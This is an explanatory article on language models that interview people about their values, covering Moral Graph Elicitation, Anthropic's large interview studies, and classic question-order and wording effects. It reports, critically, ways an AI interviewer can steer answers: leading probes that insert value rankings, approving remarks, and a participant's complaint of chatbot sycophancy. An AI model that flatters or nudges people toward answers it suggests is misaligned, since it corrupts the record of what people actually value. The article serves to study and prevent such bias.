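# Language models as interviewers about people's values: risks and safeguards

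## How a language model interviews people about their values

An AI interviewer is a language model that asks a person questions and usually writes its own follow-up questions, or probes, after reading the answers. Technology companies, polling firms and university researchers now use AI interviewers to interview hundreds or thousands of people at a time. Some of these interviews cover what people value and how an AI system should behave given those values. Value elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state their values so that others can record and use them.

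Developers want such records because somebody has to decide how a chatbot answers when people disagree about the right answer. If a user asks for advice about an abortion, the reply depends on choices the developer made in training. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) noted that teams inside large companies currently make these choices, and argued that the people a model affects should be able to recognise and endorse the values behind it. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, gave a similar reason for its Public Record, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans. It said that AI companies should not set the direction of AI alone. Only 15% of respondents trusted those companies to make decisions about the development and use of AI, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. A company with so little public trust could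 gain legitimacy as well as information by consulting the public, which is one reason to look closely at how it does so.

The Public Record was a questionnaire in which respondents picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and marked which of 20 possible harms worried them. Fixed lists make answers easy to count and compare, and the polling firm YouGov could recruit people who had never used AI. But respondents could choose only from what the researchers had thought of, and their answers didn't show why they chose as they did. Another approach is to let people vote on statements. In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project of Anthropic's, participants wrote short statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's, and the statements with broad support became principles for training. Klingefjord and colleagues objected that the results mixed different kinds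 of statements. "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice" both came through as shared values, though the first looks like a vague aspiration and the second like a policy. Two people who vote for the same statement may also have quite different things in mind, which an interviewer can ask them about.

### Values, attitudes and preferences

A value is a lasting idea of what matters that guides choices across many situations. Someone who thinks that children should look after their ageing parents will consider that when choosing a job, a flat or a holiday. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a dislike of the new bus lane outside one's house. A preference ranks the options at hand, such as tea over coffee this afternoon. Attitudes and preferences often rest on values, but nobody can reliably infer the values from them. Two neighbours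 may both oppose the bus lane, one to keep the street quiet and the other to protect the corner shop. Most people also hold several values that conflict, and their value priorities are the relative weights they give those values at a given moment.

Klingefjord and colleagues define values more narrowly, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, as criteria that a person uses in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. In their example, a person choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants a place that is open and that allows an intimate conversation. The first criterion is only practical, but the second counts as a value because it reflects something the person cares about. Values in this sense belong to particular kinds of situation and are much more specific than "friendship" or "honesty".

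Any record of values will contain random error and bias. Somebody who measures a room by pacing it out gets a slightly different figure each time, and this random error shrinks as more attempts are averaged. Somebody who uses a tape measure with the first two centimetres cut off gets a figure two centimetres too high every time, and repeating the measurement doesn't reduce this bias. If each recorded answer is the true answer plus a constant bias *b* and random noise of typical size σ, then the average of *n* independent answers is off by *b* plus something of the order of σ/√*n*, which shrinks as *n* grows.

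The sampling error in the Public Record was ±0.6 percentage points for the whole country and ±9.1 for Wyoming, where the sample was far smaller. With tens of thousands of interviews, random error hardly matters for the overall figures. But if an AI interviewer words a question in a way that suggests an answer, it may do so in every interview, in which case adding more interviews won't reduce the bias.

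### The stages of an AI interview

A person's opinion can pass through eight stages before it changes an AI system. People set the limits for most of these stages, largely through the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. The model still decides a good deal within those limits.

| Stage | What happens | Where the model makes a choice |
|---|---|---|
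| Invitation | The organisation decides whom to ask and what to tell them | Usually nowhere, unless a model drafts the invitation |
| Scripted questions | Every participant answers the same main questions | Which questions to propose, if it drafts the script; when to move on to the next one |
| Follow-ups | The model reads each answer and writes a probe | Which part of the answer to pursue, in what words, and when to stop |
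| Summary | The model condenses the conversation into a short text | What the person's main point was, and what to leave out |
| Approval | The person accepts, edits or rejects the text | How to ask for approval, and how to reword the text if it makes the edits |
| Coding | A classifier, here a language model that sorts transcripts, assigns categories | Which category fits, and sometimes what the categories are |
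| Aggregation | Analysts merge, count and rank the results | Which similar statements to treat as one, and which quotations stand for the rest |
| Use | The organisation applies the record to training, products or policy | Whether a given response honours a recorded value, if a model does the grading |

Few studies go through all eight. Some have no summary for the person to approve, and the classifier works straight from the transcript.

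An AI interview differs most from a questionnaire in its follow-up questions, which designers restrict in different ways. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents a free interviewing platform for researchers, with a system prompt that includes advice from sociology. The model should let respondents raise topics themselves, ask for concrete events rather than abstractions, and try to understand people as they understand themselves. YouGov forbids its interviewer to answer any of respondents' questions, citing neutrality in its *AI-powered interviews · FAQs*.

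### Moral Graph Elicitation

The first of the two cases is a trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, with a grant from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The interviewer was GPT-4, which is now outdated, but the trial is still unusual because its designers built the whole interview around values. Klingefjord and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. They called the procedure Moral Graph Elicitation.

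Each participant began by picking one of three requests that a user might send to a chatbot. In the first, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, a user asks which weapons the January 6 rioters used. The participant then told the interviewer what a chatbot should consider when replying.

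People tend to answer such a question with a rule or a slogan, so the designers had instructed GPT-4 to look for what lay behind it. GPT-4 usually began by asking what the participant paid attention to when making such a choice. If the participant offered a rule, it could ask what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask for an episode from the participant's own life. If none came to mind, it could ask about somebody the participant admired and what that person would pay attention to. Once it had a list of these points, GPT-4 checked that they mattered to the participant in themselves and not just as means to an end.

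A second prompt turned the list into a values card, a short statement of one value with a title, a summary and the points of attention. Participants could edit the card until they were satisfied. For example, "talk to the local religious leader" might become a card about helping the girl find wise people in her own life. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

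In the last step, each participant read three stories, also written by GPT-4. In each story, a fictional person who used to act on one participant's value now acted on another's, and the reader said whether that person had become wiser. The answers supplied the links in the moral graph, a network of 85 values. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the whole process, and the language model processed about 35,000 tokens (word fragments) per person.

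Some 89% of participants felt well represented, and the procedure scored higher on every question about legitimacy than two rounds of statement voting that the same researchers ran with comparable samples. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's plainer account of the trial, reports that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. These ratings measure how people felt about the process, and the institute itself expected satisfaction to fall once a moral graph had consequences that some people disliked. The 71% may have felt this way because the interviewer helped them put into words what they already valued, or because it talked some of them into a more agreeable version of it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the interviewer was meant to move people off their first answer.

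The researchers wanted to produce an alignment target, a body of data that developers can turn into a training objective. In 2024 they had not yet trained a model on the graph, but they were preparing to train one on a larger graph.

### Anthropic Interviewer

The second case is much larger and less specifically about values. Anthropic (2025) introduced its Anthropic Interviewer tool on 4 December 2025 with a test on 1,250 professionals from crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative occupations. The interviews covered how they used AI at work and how they felt about it. Claude drafted the interview plan from the research goals, staff edited it, and Claude then held conversations of 10 to 15 minutes. Afterwards a researcher worked with the model on the analysis, while a separate AI tool grouped the transcripts by theme. The system prompt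 contained the researchers' hypotheses about each group. Survey organisations generally try to keep such expectations from their interviewers, because an interviewer who knows what the researchers expect to find may probe harder for it.

In the test interviews, 65% of participants described AI's main role in their work as assisting them and 35% as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude showed an almost even split, with 47% assisting and 49% doing tasks. Anthropic lists several possible reasons for the gap, including that the two groups of people differed and that people may see their use of AI as more collaborative than it is. Although 97% of participants felt that the interview had captured their thoughts well, this does not show whether their descriptions matched how they used AI.

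On the day of the launch, the company also opened a public interview to Claude.ai users. The study stayed open for a week, and users with accounts at least two weeks old might see a pop-up invitation. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The company believes this is the largest qualitative study ever, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* calls the claim plausible; the largest earlier studies had about 60,000 participants at most.

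Claude asked all participants a set list of questions, first about their hopes and then about their concerns, and adapted its follow-ups to their replies. The opening question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Classifiers built on Claude then assigned each person one main hope and any number of concerns. The most common hope, at 19%, was "professional excellence", which meant handing routine work to AI to concentrate on more valuable work. Many people started with this hope but moved to another when the interviewer asked what it would make possible for them. A wish to automate e-mail, for example, became a wish for more time with family. In the terms above, the follow-up led them from a preference to a value. The published percentages therefore depend partly on how far the interviewer pressed each person.

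The results depend just as much on who took part. The participants had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and nearly half lived in North America or Western Europe, while only about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. The Public Record, a survey of the general population, allows a rough check. In it, 64% of Americans marked job loss as a worry, whereas about 25% of North Americans raised jobs or the economy in the interviews. Enthusiasm among Claude users explains some of the gap, but the survey figure was still 54% among Americans who use AI at work every day. Much of the rest probably comes from the method, since the survey's list reminds people of worries they would not have brought up themselves. The survey measures how many people will acknowledge a concern and the interviews measure how many volunteer it, so neither number is simply the correct one.

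As for the purpose, Anthropic told participants that it would publish the findings and use them to improve its models and services.

### Other interviewers in 2026, and what the answers have changed

Polling firms have adopted the method, mostly for market research. According to Research Live's *YouGov launches consumer sentiment AI tool*, YouGov's interviewer starts with one of more than 20 template questions about brands and then generates its own. In 2026 YouGov opened the tool to clients who commission their own studies, and it also interviews its panel members about topics in the news. OpenResearch's *Can AI help surveys keep up with how people work today?* describes a research organisation's pilot of conversational questions in a survey about employment, which is a matter of fact more than of values. California has come closest to using AI for public input on policy. Government Technology,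 a trade publication, reports that the state is asking residents about AI through its online platform Engaged California and using AI to turn their contributions into policy recommendations. The model therefore codes and aggregates contributions after residents have made them.

Evidence that interviews have changed a model or a policy is harder to find. Anthropic wrote that the 80,508 interviews inform how it builds Claude, confirmed the importance of work already under way, and led to a further study of Claude's effects on wellbeing. The team responsible says on Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page that it turns its findings into changes to Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements, but it does not link any particular change to a particular finding. Anthropic also called its 2026 policy proposals "relevant" to the Public Record results, which is a weaker claim than saying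 the results led to them. The follow-up study is a real consequence, but a participant might expect more from an invitation that mentions improving the model.

Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, describes a problem with public consultation that predates AI. In nearly two decades of work with American local governments, he has found that they collect opinions diligently but do little with them. The public seems to be aware of this. In a 2023 survey cited in OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, fewer than one in three people expected their government to adopt an opinion expressed in a public consultation.

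### The case for the method

The plainest argument for interviewing with a language model is the cost of human labor. At 10 to 15 minutes each, 80,508 interviews amount to roughly 13,000 to 20,000 hours of conversation. The conversations alone would take one full-time interviewer seven to ten years, and that person would need to speak 70 languages. Geiecke and Jaravel could run thousands of interviews within hours. They questioned 422 French voters in the week before the 2024 legislative election, when it would have been hard to assemble a team of human interviewers in time.

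AI interviews may also reach a wider range of people, though this advantage is more qualified. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2026) observes that ordinary consultations tend to attract the "usual suspects". An interview that people can take at home, in their own language and at any hour removes some of the obstacles to taking part. Some of the French voters also said they preferred the AI because it did not judge them. But who takes part still depends on recruitment. The 500 Americans in the Moral Graph trial resembled the US population in age, sex and politics because the researchers recruited them that way, while a pop-up on Claude.ai reaches only that site's users.

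The argument most relevant to values is that people answer in their own words. Geiecke and Jaravel used an AI to interview 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning, and respondents wrote 142% more than others did in plain text boxes. The interviewees mentioned pets as often as religion and spirituality, which the researchers doubt they would have anticipated when drawing up a list. Trained sociologists judged the AI's interviews comparable to what an average human expert could have done in the same text chat. A separate team graded the AI's transcripts alongside interviews by sociologists and rated the AI close to the human standard. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Sepulvado, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,800 web respondents for the research organisation NORC. A probing chatbot also obtained more detailed and informative answers there, although respondents enjoyed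 the survey slightly less.

In a study by Cuevas and colleagues, which Geiecke and Jaravel discuss, people were more satisfied with a language model that adapted its follow-up questions than with one that asked everyone the same ones. However, their answers were no richer by the researchers' measures. Some of the benefit that other studies have found may therefore come from asking any follow-up question, which a fixed script can do with much less risk of leading the respondent.

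Longer answers are not necessarily more truthful. The best evidence on this point comes from economics. Chopra and Haaland used AI interviews to ask people why they did or did not invest in the stock market, and the answers predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later. Interviews about investment can be compared with a later decision, but it is much less clear what to compare with someone's statement that a chatbot should put honesty before tact.

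## The order and wording of the main questions

Researchers can test whether the order or wording of questions changes people's answers about their values, even though they can't check those answers against people's true values. In a split-ballot experiment, they give random halves of a sample different versions of the questions. Because the split is random, the halves should hold the same views on average, so any difference in their answers beyond sampling error must come from the questions. A difference caused by which question came earlier is called an order effect, and one caused by phrasing is called a wording effect. Survey researchers have run such experiments since the 1940s, and the same effects can occur with an AI interviewer's scripted questions.

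### How an earlier question changes a later answer

In a 1948 experiment reported by Hyman and Sheatsley, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among respondents who were first asked whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute this to a norm of evenhandedness. Respondents who have just claimed a right for American reporters can hardly refuse it to Russian ones without seeming unfair. Without the earlier question, they may think only about communism.

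An earlier question can also bring something to mind. *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (Austin, Hohe and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard account, in which a person works out what a question means, recalls some relevant thoughts, weighs them and picks a response. People recall only some of their possible thoughts about a subject, and recent thoughts come most easily. A woman who has just described her father's illness will probably think of medicine if she is then asked what AI is good for.

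An earlier question can also set a standard of comparison. In a 1979 experiment by Schuman and Presser, 61% of Americans said that a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion when asked this first, but only 48% said so after a question about a baby with a probable serious defect. One explanation is that a weaker reason looks weaker still after a very strong one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Another is that people take the second question to mean every reason except a birth defect, because they have already answered a question about that. But when other researchers asked respondents to explain their answers about the married woman, no respondent mentioned birth defects.

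Some of these effects have held up better than others. Schuman and Presser repeated the reporters experiment in 1980 and found a much smaller difference. Between 2013 and 2015, Stark and colleagues repeated the abortion experiment and one on election spending with 25,640 people in 12 countries. In the original 1947 spending experiment, support for letting businesses spend money on elections rose from 13% to 24% when people had just answered the same question about labour unions. In the 2014 American sample, it rose by only 5 points. The effect appeared in nearly all the countries where people favoured one side and in none where they viewed the two alike, which makes sense because people without a favourite have no unfairness to correct.

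The abortion results fit the two explanations less well. Order made no difference in Japan, although people there saw a large contrast between the two reasons. It did matter in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where people had rated the two reasons about equally and neither explanation should apply. Researchers can therefore show that order matters without always knowing why, and they can't assume that an effect will be the same size for another question or country.

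An AI interview can influence answers to later questions, just as an earlier survey question can. Austin and colleagues randomly assigned 2,243 people in the United States to different combinations of fixed questions and AI interviews about immigration and tariffs. People who talked to the AI before answering the fixed question on immigration were more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay under certain conditions, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. The interview made no such difference on tariffs. The design doesn't completely isolate the effect of order, because only the people who talked first read a line asking for a summary "now that you have discussed this and thought it through".

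The fixed question also affected the reasons people gave in the interview. The researchers compared how often people gave each of 41 reasons for their positions, depending on whether the fixed question came before or after the interview. The frequencies differed reliably for about nine of the reasons (22%), compared with about two expected by chance. Supporters of tariffs, for instance, talked more about domestic production if they had answered the fixed question first and more about protecting jobs if they had started with the interview. This is a serious problem for a project about values, because the interviewer is there to collect people's reasons.

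### Two ways of asking the same thing

The standard example of a wording effect is Rugg's experiment on free speech, published in 1941. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% of Rugg's respondents said the government should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 54% said it should forbid them, although the two answers are logically the same. Using four experiments with 1,008 German adults, *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (Hippler and Schwarz, 1986) traced the gap to indifferent people, who say no to both questions because they don't want to ban the thing or endorse it. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (Holleman, 2006) likewise concluded that people bring similar attitudes to both questions but translate them differently into yes and no.

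Later experiments have given mixed results. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reports that the size and even the direction of the forbid/allow effect vary between questions and between studies, although a meta-analysis still found a large average effect. The paper's own 12 experiments tested 13 pairs of opposite adjectives in questions about the quality of a text, and only five pairs had a consistent effect across the studies. For one of these pairs, "personal" and "impersonal", readers judged a text to be more personal when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was.

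The word "welfare" has a far steadier effect. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, asks whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. In 1985, 65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor" and 19% said the same about "welfare", as Smith reported in *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter* (1987). The survey kept both versions, and Smith found in *Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (2006) that the gap averaged 43.7 points over 15 rounds between 1984 and 2004 and never fell below 38. Other wording changes had smaller effects, and some had almost none. Support for more spending was on average 26 points higher for "solving the problems of the big cities" than for "assistance to big cities", but "space exploration" and "the space exploration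 program" differed by only a tenth of a point.

Smith thinks "welfare" brings to mind waste and bureaucracy as well as poverty. People who opposed more spending on welfare tended to complain that their taxes were too high, but people who opposed more assistance to the poor did not. He also tested the idea that "welfare" is a code word for race and found that answers to the two questions were about equally related to racial attitudes. The questions therefore measure partly different things, and Smith thinks that even together they show only a small part of what the public thinks about public assistance.

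Few people would have guessed that "welfare" would matter so much and "program" so little. Public debate about AI includes many words that might affect answers as "welfare" did. An interviewer could call the same chatbot behaviour "safety rules", "restrictions" or "censorship", and the answers would probably differ depending on the term used.

### The magic wand and the question after it

Two transcripts published by participants show the order of questions in Anthropic's 80,508 interviews in more detail. One is in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, and the other is in a file repository called *what the ai*. In both, Claude said it would ask about the person's vision for AI's role in their life. It asked what they had last used a chatbot for, and then what they would choose if a magic wand let AI help with anything in their life. It followed up on that wish, and then asked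 about a time when AI had brought it closer. Claude asked only in the second half whether AI might develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value".

Asking participants about their last use of a chatbot may have influenced what they then wished for. These two participants had both last used one for programming, and both then wished for help with their own projects, one with planning and research and the other with 3D modelling for games. Two cases are too few to show that the question caused this. But "professional excellence" was the most common hope in the whole study, and a first question about family or health might have produced a different ranking.

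The question about concerns asked what would go against the good future that people had just spent several minutes describing. The blogger wanted to stay the "conductor" of the work and objected to tools that take over. The participant who wanted a partner for 3D modelling objected to AI-generated art. Each raised a different concern only at the end, when Claude asked whether it had missed anything. The blogger described a chatbot that had made a bad mental state worse, and the other participant complained of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. Anthropic's chart of concerns draws on answers to the earlier question, so it may not include concerns raised this late.

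Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It writes that participants may have dwelt on the positive, and on tensions between their hopes and fears, because of the order of the questions and because they already found Claude useful. It excluded people who never answered the question about concerns, but adds that the others may have been making less effort by the time they reached it.

This matters because one of the study's main findings is that hopes and fears occur together in the same person. Anthropic measured five pairs, such as emotional support and emotional dependence. Some 16% of people mentioned the support as a benefit, 12% mentioned the dependence as a harm, and 22% mentioned at least one of the two, which means that about 6% mentioned both. If the two were unrelated, the expected share would be 16% of 12%, or about 2%. The ratio is therefore

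0.06 / (0.16 × 0.12) ≈ 3.1,

which agrees, allowing for rounding, with the 3.0 that Anthropic gives as the highest of the five. The lowest was 1.6.

Anthropic uses this spread to answer the objection about order. It argues that if the structure of the interview had produced the link between hopes and fears, the ratios should have been roughly equal across all five pairs and all groups of people, and they weren't. But the interview could still have produced part of the link. If it multiplied every ratio by the same factor, that factor could be as high as 1.6 without contradicting any of the results. At 1.6, the weakest of the five links would come entirely from the interview.

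Order effects need not be uniform. Austin and colleagues found one on immigration and none on tariffs. Somebody who has just praised AI for emotional support, and is then asked for something contrary to it, will quickly think of dependence. A person who hopes to start a business with AI has less reason to think of other people losing their jobs, and the link was in fact weakest for the economic pair. Asking for a wish and then for its opposite would therefore probably produce uneven ratios too.

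Anthropic has a better argument, based on what people said. Those who were excited about emotional support worried more about becoming dependent on it than about being unable to get it. The phrase "contrary to your vision" directs people towards obstacles to that vision, so the question doesn't seem to have prompted their worry about dependence. Hopes and fears probably do go together, but we can't tell how strongly without a group that heard the questions in a different order.

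### Why 64% worried about jobs in one study and 25% in the other

The same sequence affected how often people mentioned particular fears. In the Public Record survey, 64% of Americans worried about job loss, while 24.6% of North Americans raised jobs and the economy in the interviews. Both studies took place in late 2025, so events can't explain much of this 39-point gap. The interview category was also broader, since it included inequality and stagnant wages, so a strict comparison would make the gap wider.

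Some of the gap comes from who took part. The interview participants selected themselves twice, first by choosing to use Claude and then by accepting an invitation to talk about AI. YouGov's panel members are also volunteers, but they had not signed up because they liked a particular chatbot, and Anthropic weighted their answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. In the survey, worry about job loss fell from 70% among people who didn't use AI to 54% among those who used it daily at work. Using these daily users as a stand-in for Claude users narrows the gap by 10 points, to about 29.

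The stand-in is a rough one. People who worry about their jobs may have ignored the invitation, or they may have welcomed the chance to complain. A small calculation shows how strong the first tendency would have to be to explain everything. Suppose that 54% of the people who saw the invitation were worried, and that they were *r* times as likely to accept it as the rest. The worried share of the participants is then

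0.54*r* / (0.54*r* + 0.46),

which comes to 24.6% only if *r* is about 0.28. People without the worry would have had to accept more than three and a half times as readily as people with it. That seems too much for a pop-up about one's vision for AI, although Anthropic has published nothing that would settle it. Selection could also have worked the other way. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that participants in jobs more exposed to AI, and those early in their careers, were more concerned about displacement. Claude may well have more users of both kinds than the general population does.

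The most likely source of the remaining difference is the survey's list of harms, which reminded people of worries they might not have raised themselves. The survey also defined worry broadly. Respondents used a five-point scale to rate each harm they had flagged, and Anthropic counted anyone who chose one of the top four points as worried, including those who were only somewhat worried.

Other figures from the two studies fit this explanation. Interviewees raised 2.3 concerns on average. In the survey, 64%, 56% and 52% of people worried about the three most common harms, and at least a quarter worried about each of the other 17, so the average respondent had about six worries or more. The difference also extends beyond jobs. Among survey respondents, 56% worried about becoming dependent on AI for their thinking, but only 16% of interviewees worldwide raised the loss of their own abilities.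 Enthusiasm for AI doesn't explain this gap, because even 46% of survey respondents who used AI daily at work shared the worry.

The order of the interview questions probably lowered the number as well. Someone who has just wished for more time with their children, and is thinking about developments that would go against that wish, may not think of unemployment. But the interviews differed from the survey in the list, the threshold for counting a worry, the order and the phrasing of the question, so it is impossible to calculate how much each difference contributed to the 29 points. The survey also doesn't provide a clean comparison on order, because Anthropic's summary doesn't state whether respondents saw the list of hopes before the list of harms.

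An experiment could separate most of these effects. Anthropic could invite one group of Claude users and randomly assign each person to a list or an open question, and to hopes first or concerns first, which makes four versions. Comparing versions that differ only in format would measure the effect of the list, and comparing versions that differ only in order would measure the effect of order. Self-selection would affect all four groups alike, so to measure it, Anthropic would also have to give the same interview to a sample of the general population.

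### When each person gets different questions

A questionnaire at least puts the same badly worded question to everyone. If the wording adds the same bias *b* to every answer, *b* drops out when analysts subtract one group's average from another's, so the difference is right even though both averages are wrong. Stark and colleagues found something close to this when they compared countries' results under two question orders. The correlations between the two sets of results were between 0.91 and 0.99, so a researcher who only wanted to know where support was higher would have reached nearly the same conclusion with either order. The bias cancels only approximately, since the order of the abortion questions moved answers by 11 points in Norway and 3 in Sweden.

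A language model that rewords or reorders the main questions to suit each person removes this protection, because *b* now depends on who is answering. Suppose a model picks up the vocabulary of the people it talks to, so that 80% of the conservatives in a sample hear a question about "welfare" and 20% hear one about "assistance to the poor", with the proportions reversed for progressives. Suppose also that the two groups hold exactly the same views and would answer each version as Americans did in 1985. Recorded support for more spending would then be 28.4% among conservatives and 55.6% among progressives. Analysts would report a 27-point political divide that was entirely due to the interviewer's wording.

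Interviewing more people doesn't reduce this error. The error is also hard to detect afterwards, because analysts already expect conservatives and progressives to differ, and they would have to compare the wording of thousands of questions to notice a problem.

In the two published transcripts, Claude kept the core of its main questions constant but varied the words around them. It introduced the magic wand question to the blogger as a chance to "think bigger picture" and to the other participant as "something more aspirational". It also commented on each person's previous answer first, so the lead-in to the question about concerns differed somewhat between them. These changes are much smaller than swapping "welfare" for "assistance to the poor", and they may have had no effect on the results. But an organisation that lets a model improvise this part of the interview is assuming they have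 no effect without having tested it.

### Random order and random wording

The remedy is to choose at random what the designer or the model would otherwise decide. Staff write two or more versions of a main question in advance, preferably including words that people on different sides of the issue would use. The software picks a version at random for each participant, the model presents it word for word, and the record shows which version the person saw. The software can also randomize the order of topics. With tens of thousands of participants, each version still gets a very large sample.

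Random assignment keeps the effect from correlating with a person's politics, language or mood, and it lets analysts measure the effect's size. It doesn't remove the effect from any single answer. The average of 37% and 73% is 55%, but there is no reason to think that 55% of Americans in 1948 had a settled wish to admit communist reporters. If two versions give nearly the same result, analysts can combine them. If the results differ widely, analysts should publish both, because an average would hide how much the answer depended on the question.

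Some questions need rewording before their order can be switched. For example, people can't say what would be contrary to their vision until they have described one. If one group were asked that question after the wish question, while another started with "What worries you about AI?", the groups would differ in both wording and order. To test the effect of order alone, both groups would have to be asked the same neutral question, one before the wish question and the other after it.

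None of this takes special software. The platform that Austin and colleagues used could not assign people at random, so they built each version as a separate interview and used an ordinary survey program to assign people to one at random. Designers who want the model to adapt its main questions, perhaps by using simpler words with a teenager, can similarly give a random share of participants the fixed script and see whether the adapted questions lead to different answers.

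## Follow-up questions and the interviewer's reactions

Designers can write the main questions in advance and test different versions. They have less control over follow-up questions, because the model writes these during the interview in response to answers nobody else has read. The model also reacts to answers with thanks, paraphrases or praise, and each reaction can suggest that one answer is better than another. Human interviewers pose the same problem, and survey researchers have long disagreed about how much freedom interviewers should have.

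### Reading the script or explaining the question

In 1990 the survey methodologists Fowler and Mangione defended standardised interviewing, a strict approach in which the interviewer reads every question exactly as written and adds no comment. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer repeats the question or asks for the respondent's own interpretation. Since everyone hears the same words, differences between answers should come from the respondents, not the interviewers. Psychologists do much the same when they give tests. Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) quote an intelligence test manual that lets the examiner say "Tell me more about it" but forbids leading questions and any change of wording.

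Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, objected that survey interviews with strict rules rely on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. Under those rules, an interviewer and a respondent who understand a word differently can't sort it out as they would in conversation, so respondents who hear identical words may in effect answer different questions.

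Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, tested the dispute in an experiment. Respondents answered questions from American government surveys about fictional scenarios, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was whether the household had bought furniture, which was easy to answer when the receipt was for an end table but hard when it was for a floor lamp, because the survey doesn't count lamps as furniture. Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, report that answers in the easy cases were nearly perfect with either method. In the hard cases, respondents were right 28% of the time with a strict interviewer and 87% of the time with one who could explain the question freely. The freer interviews took more than three times as long.

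A field study with people's own purchases had a similar result. After a strict interview, 57% of the purchases people listed fitted the official definitions, compared with 95% after a conversational one. Respondents rarely asked for the explanations that helped them. In the interviews the researchers analysed for this, interviewers gave 96% of their help without being asked.

Interviewers with more freedom may influence the answers more. West, Conrad and colleagues tested this in a national face-to-face survey and found that more freedom produced better answers without substantially increasing differences between interviewers (*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?*, 2018). In practice, few organisations consistently give interviewers either complete freedom or none (Conrad and Schober, *Clarifying Question Meaning*, 2000).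 Some, for example, let interviewers read out a prepared explanation when a respondent asks for one.

These experiments are a good reason to let an AI interviewer explain its questions. They are less relevant to follow-ups about values. A statistics agency can decide what counts as furniture, but an interview about values is meant to record what the respondent means by a word like "respect", and an interviewer who defines the word replaces that meaning. A designer could therefore give the model prepared explanations of terms in the questions, such as what "AI" covers, and forbid it to explain terms in the answers. YouGov's interviewer answers no questions, which is simpler but leaves misunderstandings uncorrected. A model that explains only on request would probably not do much better, since people seldom ask.

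### Neutral and leading probes

Unlike a leading probe, a neutral probe asks for more without suggesting an answer. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) defines a leading question as one that "introduces new content, embeds presuppositions, or evaluates the interviewee's response". This definition is precise enough to apply to transcripts.

Suppose somebody says, "A chatbot should tell my mother the truth about her illness, but it shouldn't frighten her." The table shows some follow-ups to this invented answer. The first four rows give the purposes of the probes that *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues, 2025) took from interviewing theory.

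| Purpose | Neutral probe | Leading probe | What the leading probe adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation | "What would that conversation be like?" | "How upset would she be if it gave her the statistics?" | An assumption that statistics would upset her |
| Recall an event | "Can you think of a time when something like this came up?" | "Can you tell me about a time when a doctor was too blunt with her?" | An assumption that a doctor was too blunt |
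| Clarify a word | "What do you mean by 'frighten'?" | "So kindness matters more to you than complete honesty?" | A ranking of two values that the person hasn't ranked |
| Explain a reason | "Why do you think so?" | "Is that because people need hope?" | A ready-made reason |
| Keep the person talking | "Thank you. Is there anything you'd add?" | "That's a very compassionate view. Is there anything you'd add?" | Approval of one half of the answer |

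A tired participant may answer the question about kindness and honesty with "I suppose so". The transcript then contains a value priority that came from the interviewer. If the participant gives reasons for it, an analyst who reads only the participant's side will find nothing wrong.

A neutrally worded probe can still skew an interview. The question about "frighten" will produce several sentences about fear and kindness, whereas "What do you mean by 'the truth'?" would produce several about honesty. Both are neutrally worded, but a model that usually asks about the gentler half of an answer will fill its transcripts with gentle values. Even the standard probes of strict interviewing may not be neutral. Conrad and Schober argue that an interviewer who repeats the question, or asks for the respondent's own interpretation, implies that the respondent's reading of the question is the intended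 one.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tested which kinds of probe work best. They had GPT-4o interview 64 Americans about stress caused by technology, using only one kind of probe with each person, and rated the 1,287 replies. Asking why worked worst. It produced replies that were less relevant than those to requests for an example or a clarification, and less specific and less clear than those to requests for an example or a description. Each group had only 16 people, and one researcher rated most of the replies, so the exact ranking may not hold elsewhere.

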